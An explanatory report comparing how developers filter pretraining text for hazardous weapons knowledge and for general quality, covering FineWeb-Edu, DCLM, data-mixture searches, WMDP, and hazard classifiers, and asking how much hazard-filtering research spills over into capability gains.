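# Filtering Hazardous Training Text and Selecting Useful Training Text: How Far the Two Kinds of Research Share Methods and Findings

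## Why developers filter training text for quality and for hazard

Data filtering means choosing which text to use in training a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers discard text that would make the model worse in general, such as spam and garbled lists of keywords. Some also discard text that would make the model better at something they do not want it to do, such as explaining how to build a weapon. Both kinds of filtering require a way to score billions of documents and training runs to measure the effect of removing text. A laboratory may therefore also learn how to build a more capable model from research on keeping weapons knowledge out of one. The size of that side effect matters to anyone who funds such research or assigns it to AI agents.

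### Pretraining and the text behind it

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a developer runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct next token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet work as an assistant. Later stages, together called post-training, teach the model to follow instructions and, if the developer wishes, to refuse some of them.

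Most training text comes from the web. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, but most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Its October 2026 release alone holds 2.16 billion pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the company Hugging Face reduced 96 of these snapshots to 15 trillion tokens, which the team estimated was enough to train a model with more than 500 billion parameters.

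What a model reads in pretraining decides much of what it can do afterwards, and even a small amount of text can give it a capability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was trained on English pages with occasional French phrases, yet researchers could draw basic French out of it. Penedo and colleagues hold that the preparation of a data set can have a huge effect on a model's general ability, and they add that companies often guard their methods as trade secrets. Bengio and colleagues observe, however, that since January 2025 a growing part of the improvement in models has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

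### Two aims

A quality filter keeps the text that developers expect to make a model more capable. It can be a crude rule, such as dropping every page that contains a curly bracket, or a classifier, a small model that gives each page a score. Penedo and colleagues narrowed more than fifty candidate filters from earlier work to a handful, then used a classifier to select FineWeb-Edu, a subset of highly educational pages. Developers usually go through the data only once or a few times in pretraining, so a filter that removes too much leaves too little to train on.

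A hazard filter removes text from which a model would learn a dangerous capability. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic aimed theirs at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wanted to lower scores on tests of harmful capability as much as possible while lowering scores on tests of harmless capability as little as possible. Checking the effect on harmless capability requires measuring how removing a given kind of text changes general ability, which developers of quality filters also want to know.

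Harmful text is hard to distinguish from harmless text because much knowledge is dual-use. A page on growing viruses may help a vaccine maker as well as a terrorist. Chen and colleagues treat it as an open question how precisely a filter can separate the two uses. Some safety filtering does not attempt the distinction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a recent language model's training text, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

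Developers could instead leave the dangerous text in and suppress the capability afterwards, either by training the model to refuse or by unlearning, which alters a finished model to remove chosen knowledge. Rathi and Radford review both methods and find that they have worked poorly. Users get round refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) or with fine-tuning (a short round of further training), and current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, because the developer cannot watch how people use them. In *Deep Ignorance*, which reports an experiment with such models, researchers at the non-profit laboratory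 EleutherAI reason that a model ignorant of bomb-making is of little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. Filtering also has limits. EleutherAI found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who favoured unlearning, warned in *The WMDP Benchmark* that users can put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning. Developers can combine the two approaches, as the makers of Beam did by adding safety training to their filter.

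### The vocabulary of filtering experiments

Most classifier-based filters score each document and remove those that score above or below a set threshold. For example, a hazard filter that removes text scoring above 0.9 would remove a page on anthrax weapons that its classifier scored at 0.97.

Precision is the share of flagged text that the filter was right to flag. Recall is the share of the target text that it flagged. Suppose that 50 documents in a collection of 1,000 are hazardous, and that a filter flags 60 documents, 45 of them hazardous. Its precision is 45/60, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 45/50, or 90 per cent. F1 combines the two figures as their harmonic mean:

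F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.82. If the developer lowers the threshold until the filter flags 150 documents, 49 of them hazardous, recall rises to 98 per cent, precision falls to 33 per cent, and F1 drops to 0.49. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, so a developer who thinks missing one hazardous page is worse than losing a hundred good ones may prefer the lower threshold. Rathi and Radford set their thresholds where F1 peaked, as the fairest balance between precision and recall, but they also found that a low-quality classifier could work well at a lower threshold if the training run was large enough.

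Researchers have to train models to learn how filtering affects them, because an F1 score measures only the classifier's performance. In an ablation, they remove one ingredient, here a kind of text, and measure what changes. Penedo and colleagues, for instance, found that dropping pages with a curly bracket, which removed 2.8 per cent of the tokens, slightly improved results on a test of common sense.

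In a paired run, a team trains two models alike except that only one trains on filtered data. Chen and colleagues used this kind of ablation to test the removal of hazardous text. They drew their filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Penedo and colleagues compared quality filters in the same way, with the same architecture, parameter count and number of tokens for every model. They also trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples and starting values, and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance.

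A mixture experiment varies the proportions of different sources. A team might train ten models in which the share of computer code runs from 2 to 20 per cent, and see which does best on a test of reasoning. Such experiments would be too expensive at full size, so teams run them on small, cheap proxy models and use the results to predict how a data choice would affect a large model. The ablation models behind FineWeb had 1.71 billion parameters, while the finished data set is large enough to train a model about 300 times bigger. Researchers in both fields often worry about whether results from small models hold for large ones.

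The forget domain is the subject that the model should not learn, and the retain domain covers the subjects that it should still learn. Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities, so they made medicine the forget domain and included neighbouring biology in the retain domain. They measure the damage to the forget domain as a compute slowdown, which is how many times as much training compute a model needs on filtered data to predict medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

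### MMLU and WMDP

MMLU is the usual test of general knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, which students had gathered from free online sources. Each question offers four answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5 per cent, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 90. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9. The researchers designed the test to measure what a model learns in pretraining, so it suits comparisons between bodies of training text. Leading models have since caught up with experts on tests of this sort, but data experiments mostly use small models, whose scores can still rise or fall.

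The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the counterpart for hazards. The published version by Li and colleagues has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security (another version of the paper gives 4,157). Because a test made of real weapons instructions would spread them, specialists wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, at a cost of more than 200,000 dollars. To check whether the public questions were a good proxy, Li and colleagues held back 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy works for biosecurity, though it comes from only two models.

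A low score on WMDP suggests that a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. A model can also raise its score by exploiting the multiple-choice format. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's account, that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, so they built stricter subsets of the test. Scores on either test are hard to interpret without subtracting the 25 per cent that guessing would earn. A fall from 45 to 35 per cent, for example, halves the model's margin over chance.

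The tests also overlap. MMLU has sections on virology and computer security, and the unlearning method of Li and colleagues sharply lowered accuracy on both while barely changing overall accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report biology separately from the rest of MMLU, because an average over 57 subjects can hide a large drop in one.

### What a filtering project leaves behind

The immediate product of a hazard-filtering project is a cleaner body of text. The project also produces labelled examples, a trained classifier, software for scanning a corpus, a procedure for paired runs, measured results, and skill in the people or agents who did the work. Each of these by-products could help someone who wants a more capable model, though not all equally.

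The labelled examples and the classifier seem to have the narrowest use. O'Brien and colleagues trained a classifier on 198,184 documents to tell text related to biological threats from ordinary biology and everything else. A tool that recognises papers on dangerous viruses does not help decide whether a history essay is worth keeping. But a developer who wanted a model strong in virology could use the classifier's scores to emphasise the pages that a hazard filter would remove.

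A program that reads hundreds of millions of documents, applies a classifier and saves those that pass works equally well for selecting good prose and for removing text about pathogens. The procedure for paired runs is also the same for both purposes, since researchers must match token counts and choose reliable tests in either case. Much of this code and method is already public. Penedo and colleagues released their processing code, their evaluation set-up and all of the more than seventy models from their ablations.

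A team working on capability has little interest in whether a filter lowered a WMDP score. But EleutherAI also reported that a keyword list removed roughly a tenth of the training text without lowering scores much on most general tests, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That finding concerns data selection in general, though it comes from models of only one size.

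Skill is the hardest of the six to observe and may be the most portable. A researcher who has supervised dozens of paired runs knows which small differences are noise, and uses that knowledge on the next project. When an AI agent (a language model that plans and runs experiments over many steps) does the work, the equivalent knowledge is stored in code, logs and prompts, which a developer can copy to another team in an afternoon or use to train the next model.

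Spill-over is knowledge about making models more capable that a developer gains from hazard-filtering research and would not otherwise have had at that time. A laboratory that writes its own version of a freely available scanning tool gains something useful, but no spill-over. If its safety team discovers in March a mixing rule that its capability team would have found in June, the spill-over is a three-month lead. A filtered model that scores a point higher on MMLU does not count as spill-over until somebody works out why and applies the lesson to other text.

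So far, the visible borrowing has mostly been by safety researchers from research on selecting useful text. Chen and colleagues tried several scoring methods, including one that earlier researchers had devised to pick useful training examples. For future work they proposed data attribution, which estimates how much a given piece of training text changed a model's performance on a given test. Borrowing in the opposite direction is harder to trace, because it depends on what a developer already knew, and developers seldom disclose that. EleutherAI attributes this silence to competition and the fear of copyright suits. A university group might learn a good deal from a paired run, while a large company might learn nothing from it if the company ran its own version two years earlier and never published it.

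## How quality filters and data mixtures are made, and what they gained

Hazard-filtering research gives a laboratory a lead only if its lessons are not already available from research on quality filters. Much of that research is public, and most of it follows the same steps. Researchers choose a description of good text, train a classifier that takes little compute to recognise it, and then train small models on the text the classifier keeps to test whether the description was useful.

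### FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb-Edu starts from the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, from which Penedo and colleagues had already removed much of the spam, boilerplate and duplication. To find the educational pages, they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, score 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5. The model added up points for separate criteria, which worked better in trials than giving one overall rating. They also prompted it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

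Running a model of 70 billion parameters over the whole corpus would have taken a great deal of computing, so the team trained a far smaller one to imitate its scores. An embedding model converted each labelled page into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The team then trained a linear regression on 410,000 of the pages to predict Llama's score from those numbers, and used the other 50,000 to check it. They rounded the predictions to whole numbers and kept every page that scored 3 or more. At this threshold the small model reached an F1 of 82 per cent. That figure measures only agreement with Llama, whose scores the team treated as correct.

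Scoring all of FineWeb took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The filter kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, about 9 per cent.

The team then trained a model of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained on FineWeb. Accuracy rose from 33 to 37 per cent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions. The four-point MMLU gain widened the model's margin over chance by half. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next-best open data set on that test, needed about 300 billion to do as well. Penedo and colleagues call this almost ten times fewer tokens, though their figures give about eight. The saving was on a test of school and university knowledge, and the filter selects text that teaches that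 kind of knowledge.

The filter helped less on other tests. The team tried several thresholds and settled on 3 as the best compromise between knowledge tests and tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The classifier also raised the share of pages on education, history and politics and lowered the share on business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while those trained on plain FineWeb were better at predicting Reddit, Twitter and general web pages.

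Most of the compute went to experiments. Each test of a filter required training a model on about 28 billion tokens, and some tests of deduplication (the removal of repeated text) used 350 billion. Together, the ablations behind FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu used an estimated 80,000 H100-hours, about thirteen times the compute needed to score the whole corpus for educational value. The team also had to find benchmarks that worked for models this small. They kept those on which scores varied little between random samples of the same data, rose steadily during training, and were better than chance.

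Removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once helped less than the team had expected. It cut the data to 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on the remainder scored hardly better than one trained on data with the duplicates left in. The team then examined a snapshot from 2013, of which this procedure had kept only a tenth. A model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on text from the discarded nine-tenths, because the surviving pages contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Penedo and colleagues went back to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately. They also compared the good and bad versions of the 2013 snapshot on more than 50 simple statistics, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, and looked for values that were more common in the bad one. This gave them 16 candidate filtering rules. The best three, applied together,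 removed about 22 per cent of the tokens and raised the average score by about one per cent.

### The DCLM classifier

DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) is a public test bed for comparing filters. It supplies a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed training recipes for models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters, and 53 tests. Its makers also used a fastText classifier to build their own data set, DCLM-Baseline, from the pool. FastText is a simple program that judges a text by its words and short phrases, and it is fast enough to score a very large corpus.

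This classifier learned from examples of good text, not from text rated on a scale of educational value. According to *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on training a small model of that name, the good examples were instructions with responses, from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5, and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things as if to a five-year-old. In effect, the filter keeps pages that read like a clear answer to a question.

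DCLM chose this definition through ablations like those used for FineWeb. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) points out that this common practice assumes the data set that does best on small models will also do best on a large one. DCLM-Baseline combines the deduplication, cleaning rules and quality filter that did best in such comparisons. According to *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), the winning filter, fastText, beat a more elaborate method that prompts a large language model to judge whether each document is helpful. The finished data set holds 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the pool. Cleaning rules and deduplication removed much of the pool, and the classifier then discarded roughly nine-tenths of what remained.

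### Mixing the two in SmolLM2

The two filters define quality differently, so Ben Allal and colleagues tested whether a model would do better on a blend. They were preparing to train a model of 1.7 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens. That run cost about 250,000 dollars in computing, and they could not afford to repeat it with different data. Instead they trained models of the same size on 350 billion tokens each, some on one data set alone and some on mixtures. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, each of these runs cost about 8,000 dollars. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the share of FineWeb-Edu comes first in the last two columns.

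| Test | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 40/60 | 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 53.2 | 56.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 39.0 | 41.9 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 38.5 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 76.4 |

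FineWeb-Edu did better on the three tests of taught knowledge and DCLM on the three of common sense. The team chose the mixture with 60 per cent FineWeb-Edu, which scored close to the better data set on most tests. The evidence for that exact ratio is weak. On three tests the 40/60 mixture scored below both data sets used alone, which could be a real effect or noise. Magnusson and colleagues found that the scores of otherwise identical models of about this size can vary with a standard deviation of up to two points when the random starting values and data order change. The strongest evidence for 60/40 over 40/60 is that it scored nearly three points higher on each of the two science tests.

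After 8 trillion tokens of training, the team ran further tests and found that more DCLM slightly improved MMLU scores when the model had to name the letter of the right answer. They changed the mixture to 40 per cent FineWeb-Edu and 60 per cent DCLM. They reran the ablations for two smaller models, of 135 and 360 million parameters, and chose a different recipe, which used DCLM text scored by the FineWeb-Edu classifier, without the pages rated 0 and with only some of those rated 1 or 2.

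Mathematics and code needed a different kind of experiment, because a model shows little ability at either until it has trained for a long time. Ben Allal and colleagues took a copy of SmolLM2 after 3 trillion tokens and continued training it on a mixture that included the data set under test, while lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to zero. They used this set-up to test FineMath, a collection they had built by the FineWeb-Edu method with prompts about step-by-step reasoning. Using only the FineMath pages that scored 4 or 5, models did twice as well on one mathematics test and six times as well on another as they did with InfiMM-WebMath, an earlier open collection four times as large. These gains are large partly because the earlier scores were low, with models trained on InfiMM-WebMath getting only 14 per cent of the first test right.

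For code, the team trained a separate classifier for each of 15 programming languages. In C++, a threshold of 3 removed 77 per cent of the tokens, and the score on a coding test rose from 16.7 to 24.8. A threshold of 2 worked better for Java. It removed only 8 per cent of the tokens, and the score still rose from 17.6 to 22.7.

### Searching for the best proportions on small models

With twenty data sources, developers cannot test every mixture, so they usually search for a good one using proxy models. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes these as scaled-down versions of the model the developer means to train.

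A data mixture is a list of shares *p* = (*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ), one for each of *m* sources, that are nonnegative and sum to 1. Researchers train a small model on each of several mixtures and record its score. They then fit a function that predicts the score from the shares, and search it for the mixture with the best predicted score. Statisticians have long used the same procedure for blended products, and *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) makes the correspondence explicit by treating the text sources as components, each small run as a design point, and the fitted function as the response surface.

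Earlier methods differ mainly in how many small models they train and how they choose the mixtures. According to *FastMix* (2026), DoReMi trained one small model and adjusted each source's share by how well the model was predicting that source. RegMix trained hundreds of models on different mixtures and fitted a regression to the results. CLIMB needed fewer runs because it narrowed the search to promising mixtures over several rounds.

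The most thorough public study of the choices involved comes from the team at the Allen Institute for AI that mixed the data for Olmo 3, a family of fully open models. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, score each small model in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability that the model gives to the correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes)

If a model gives a probability of 1/32 to a correct answer ten bytes long, it scores 5 bits over 10 bytes, or 0.5, and lower is better. Unlike accuracy, this score can improve even when the model's chosen answer stays wrong, so it suits models too weak to get many questions right.

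Chen, Murray and colleagues found that the number of small runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. For *m* sources, their standard method trains 3(*m* + 1) models of 30 million parameters, or 75 models for the 24 topics they divided DCLM into. They also found that rankings of mixtures based on models of 15 million parameters or more were similar to those based on models of 1 billion, with a rank correlation above 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For models of 1 million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73. RegMix had used 512 models of that size for 17 sources.

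A search can produce a mixture that needs more text from a good source than exists. *LinMix* (2026) describes a rule that prevents this. If the corpus holds *n* sequences of text and the final run will use *b* of them, no source may exceed *n*/*b* times its natural share. With a corpus of 15 trillion tokens and a run of 5 trillion, for example, the mixture can triple the share of mathematics without repeating pages, but not quadruple it. Chen, Murray and colleagues build a limit on repetition into the search, and report that it changes the resulting mixture considerably.

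In the main test they changed the set of sources five times, as developers do when they add, remove, split or revise data, and ended with 64. Models of 1 billion parameters trained on the chosen mixture did 11.6 per cent better than models trained on the sources in their natural proportions, and the best mixture reached the same final performance in a third of the training steps. Natural proportions are a weak baseline, since a team that balanced its sources by hand would probably do better. The more useful result may be that when a source changed, the researchers could freeze the relative shares of the unaffected sources and recompute only the rest. This shortcut kept 95 per cent of the gain with 74 per cent fewer small runs. Removing hazardous pages from a source also revises it, so a developer who does this could use the same shortcut to rebalance the mixture.

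Such searches seem to work best for general ability. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny models tend to give inaccurate guidance when the aim includes mathematics and code, because they have not trained long enough to show any skill at either. Well-funded teams therefore run many experiments on mid-sized models, which many research institutes cannot afford.

### Filters since 2025

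FineWeb-Edu and DCLM date from 2024, and later teams have used them as ingredients and as the standard to beat. A common complaint is that each relies on one score and throws away about nine-tenths of the text. GneissWeb, which Emami Gohari and colleagues built at IBM, uses several weaker tests together so as to keep more. It takes in the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and retains about 10 trillion. Two fastText classifiers score each page, one borrowed from DCLM and one trained on synthetic textbooks and pages that a language model had rated as educational. Another test looks for documents that break into an unusual number of tokens for their length, which is often a sign of garbled text. There is also a readability formula designed for readers of English as a foreign language:

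readability = (words + words of three letters or fewer) / sentences

A page with 100 words, 40 of them short, in 5 sentences scores 28. A lower score means easier reading. Medical and scientific pages score high because their subjects are hard, so the team set different limits for different categories of page.

Models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on GneissWeb scored on average 2.73 percentage points higher on 11 tests than models trained on FineWeb. The lead fell to 1.75 points over 20 tests, which shows that the size of the gain depends on the choice of tests. Emami Gohari and colleagues compared GneissWeb with other data sets of more than 5 trillion tokens, so the result does not show that it is better than FineWeb-Edu for a developer who needs less text.

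*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports the opposite combination of heavy selection with several scores and a reward for variety. The researchers gave every page a DCLM score, an educational score and a score for similarity to Wikipedia. Selecting by these three scores alone produced better models than FineWeb-Edu, and rewarding variety improved them further. FineWeb-Edu beat unfiltered FineWeb by 1.4 per cent on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but by only 0.5 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter model of a different design, an early sign that a filter's advantage can shrink with scale. The advantage of DCLM-style selection shrank less, from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent.

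Other researchers train one small model to judge several things at once. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, had a language model label more than a million Romanian texts for educational value, topic, format and the level of schooling a reader would need, then trained a single classifier to predict all four labels. Their final filter used only the educational score, with a threshold of 3.5, and they used the other labels to check how it changed the corpus. Pages on food and dining were about equally common in the unfiltered English and Romanian data, but the filter raised their share in Romanian and lowered it in English. Negoiță and colleagues also describe Meta-rater, another 2025 system, which has separate classifiers for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness.

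These newer filters have mostly beaten the older ones in their makers' own tests, but the tests used different models and baselines, so the published figures can't be used to rank the filters. Some efficiency claims involve more than filtering. In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) trained a 430-million-parameter model on 72 billion tokens and came close to the average score of a similar SmolLM2 model trained on 56 times as many. He selected his text with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and its relatives, but he also changed the architecture and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and his ablations measured only the effects of those changes.

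### Labels, thresholds and the reach of small runs

Some of the knowledge behind these data sets lasts longer than the data sets themselves, which soon become outdated. Developers now know that a language model's ratings of educational value help identify text that will raise a model's test scores, and that a tiny classifier can copy those ratings. The method has worked on English web pages, mathematics, fifteen programming languages and Romanian. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extended both the FineWeb-Edu and the DCLM approach to many languages and found that they performed about equally well. A FineWeb-Edu classifier trained only on English still beat rule-based filtering in tests on models trained in English and twenty other languages.

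Some labels predict test gains because they favour text that resembles the test. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) lists translated MMLU questions among the good examples used to train one family of filters. A higher MMLU score after such filtering is therefore weaker evidence of a generally better model.

Thresholds transfer less well than labels. The best cut-off was 3 for English web pages and most programming languages, but 2 for Java. In the last stage of training SmolLM2, the team used only FineMath pages scoring 4 or more, but accepted a score of 3 from a second mathematics collection. The right threshold also depends on how much text the developer needs. Ben Allal and colleagues tried not to train on most sources more than four or five times, and a run of 11 trillion tokens on FineWeb-Edu alone would have used every page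 more than eight times. Grigorev kept web pages scoring above 2.75 in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the next, when he needed less web text. A laboratory that has tested a series of thresholds knows roughly how much a model gains from each step, and can use that knowledge again when its supply of text changes.

Much of this depends on whether small runs predict large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tested this by training 1,050 models on 25 versions of the data, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The versions included different sources, filters and thresholds. Ranking the data sets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models identified the better of two data sets for the 1-billion-parameter model about 80 per cent of the time. With 25 data sets there are 300 possible pairs, so about 60 of the choices were wrong, presumably many of them between data sets that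 were about equally good. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several sizes and extrapolating, but these did no better for the same computing budget.

Small runs predicted results on MMLU and ARC with little computing, but HellaSwag took far more, and on some tests of reading and social reasoning the small models predicted results poorly at any practical size. Measuring the probability that a model gives to the right answer, instead of its accuracy, improved predictions on several tests. With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80 per cent of the choices on five tests, including MMLU, using 0.01 per cent of the computing that the target models used.

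The gap in size also matters. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that a change in data mostly affects small and large models alike, but that models 370 times smaller than the target predicted it poorly. The Olmix results fit this pattern, since models 67 times smaller than the target worked well and models a thousand times smaller did not. FineWeb's ablation models were 300 times smaller than the largest model the data set is big enough to train. That gap is close to the range where small models start to predict poorly, though nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to models of that size.

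Some of the unreliability comes from how researchers train the small models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports, from more than 20,000 training runs, that rankings of data sets from small models trained with ordinary learning rates were often wrong. With very small learning rates, the rank correlation with the large models rose above 0.92 for all three architectures tested. This lesson should hold whatever the researchers are filtering for, so a team that learned it on text about pathogens could apply it directly to textbooks. Because it has been public since December 2025, a safety team that rediscovered it now would give its laboratory no lead.

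## How hazard filters are made, compared step by step with quality filters

A team filtering out text about pathogens follows much the same steps as the team behind FineWeb-Edu, from labelled examples to test runs. Between August 2025 and January 2026, three teams described hazard filters in enough detail to compare them with quality filters. The filters targeted biological threats, weapons of mass destruction in general, and medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous topics.

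### A word list backed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues started with labels from the makers of WMDP, who had marked 24,453 scientific papers as close to biological threats and 66,360 as general biology. They gave 15,231 of the threat-related papers to Llama 3.3 70B, which extracted scientific terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, the model checked whether each term, taken alone, pointed to biological risk. Many of the remaining terms were common throughout biology, so the team kept only those with at least 40 per cent of their occurrences in threat-related papers. The finished list has 6,178 terms.

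A simple program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, 91.58 per cent of the 410 million in the corpus, go straight into the training set. The other 8.42 per cent, about 35 million, go to ModernBERT-large, a general text model with 395 million parameters that the team had fine-tuned to recognise threat-related text.

No later stage checks the documents that the list lets through, so the list has to miss very little. It flagged 98 per cent of the threat-related documents in the team's test sets, so the two stages together could not exceed 98 per cent recall there. Its precision was only 44 to 58 per cent, depending on the test set. A possible explanation, given in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes a rival method of marking hazardous sentences instead of deleting them, is that keyword rules can't separate hazardous from harmless texts in dual-use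 fields because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure.

The classifier had a different weakness, because nearly all its labelled examples were scientific papers, while the web also contains lectures, news reports and exam questions. The team therefore had a smaller Llama model rewrite each threat-related paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages that the word list had flagged, and added texts on cybersecurity, economics and law as harmless examples.

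ModernBERT reads a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5 per cent of the text for the last, short stage of training. When they used 0.5 and ran both stages of the filter over the main corpus, it removed 0.94 per cent of documents. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold *p* would suit a developer who thinks missing a hazardous document is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as losing a harmless one. At 0.0105 that ratio is 94. The scores may not be true probabilities, and O'Brien and colleagues did not derive the threshold this way, but a very low threshold fits their stated preference for removing too much over missing something.

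They estimate that building and running the whole filter took 0.83 per cent as many arithmetic operations as training the model. More than half of those operations went on rewriting papers. Filtering took a larger share of chip time, occupying 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, against about 15,600 for one training run. The chips probably spent much of the filtering time waiting or running below full speed. Even so, a laboratory can build and run a filter of this kind once, then train many models on the filtered text.

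### Six classifiers at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising text about weapons of mass destruction. The method that needed the least compute scored a document by how densely the names of dangerous things occurred in it. Another was fastText, the program behind the DCLM filter. Two more used the "canary" method explained below, which compares how well two language models predict a document. The method that needed the most compute used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, prompted with a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful. The sixth method used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

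No labelled test set existed for comparing these methods, so the team made one. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer MMLU questions in chemistry and biology to produce harmless documents, and had a version of the model trained without refusals answer WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. On these documents, the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. The other methods they tested had lower scores. They did not score the list of names because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model. They read samples of the text it flagged and found the kind of content they had meant to remove.

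The ranking was a poor guide. The team also tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with the prompted large one, but a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that the invented test documents differed from real web pages. They also suggest that harm is too subtle to define in a prompt, and that a model learns it better from labelled examples.

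Part of the trouble may be that WMDP questions were used to produce the harmful test documents, and the same benchmark was used to measure what the trained models knew. A classifier could do well on both tests and still miss dangerous text that does not resemble a WMDP answer. *DETER* (2026), a study of methods for suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, acknowledges a similar problem. It used one classifier both to choose training text and to define part of its test text, and it warns that the two may share blind spots.

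### Labels for single tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. A history of a royal family might contain one paragraph on haemophilia, and a token filter can remove that paragraph and leave the rest. But nobody had labelled text token by token, so they had to find a way to produce the labels.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They took theirs, which had about 16,000 features, from earlier work on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After they discarded unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to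 it at four standard deviations or more above their average. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token that drew some response from at least one of these features, and repeated this step until it added no more tokens. This lets the labels cover a whole phrase about a catheter, not only the word "catheter".

They used these labels to train a less compute-intensive classifier on 8.2 million tokens. In each version, a language model converts every token into a list of numbers, and a simple linear classifier, called a probe, uses those numbers to classify the token as medical or not. They then changed the language model one step at a time. The validation tokens in the table come mostly from academic papers, and the test tokens all come from FineWeb-Edu.

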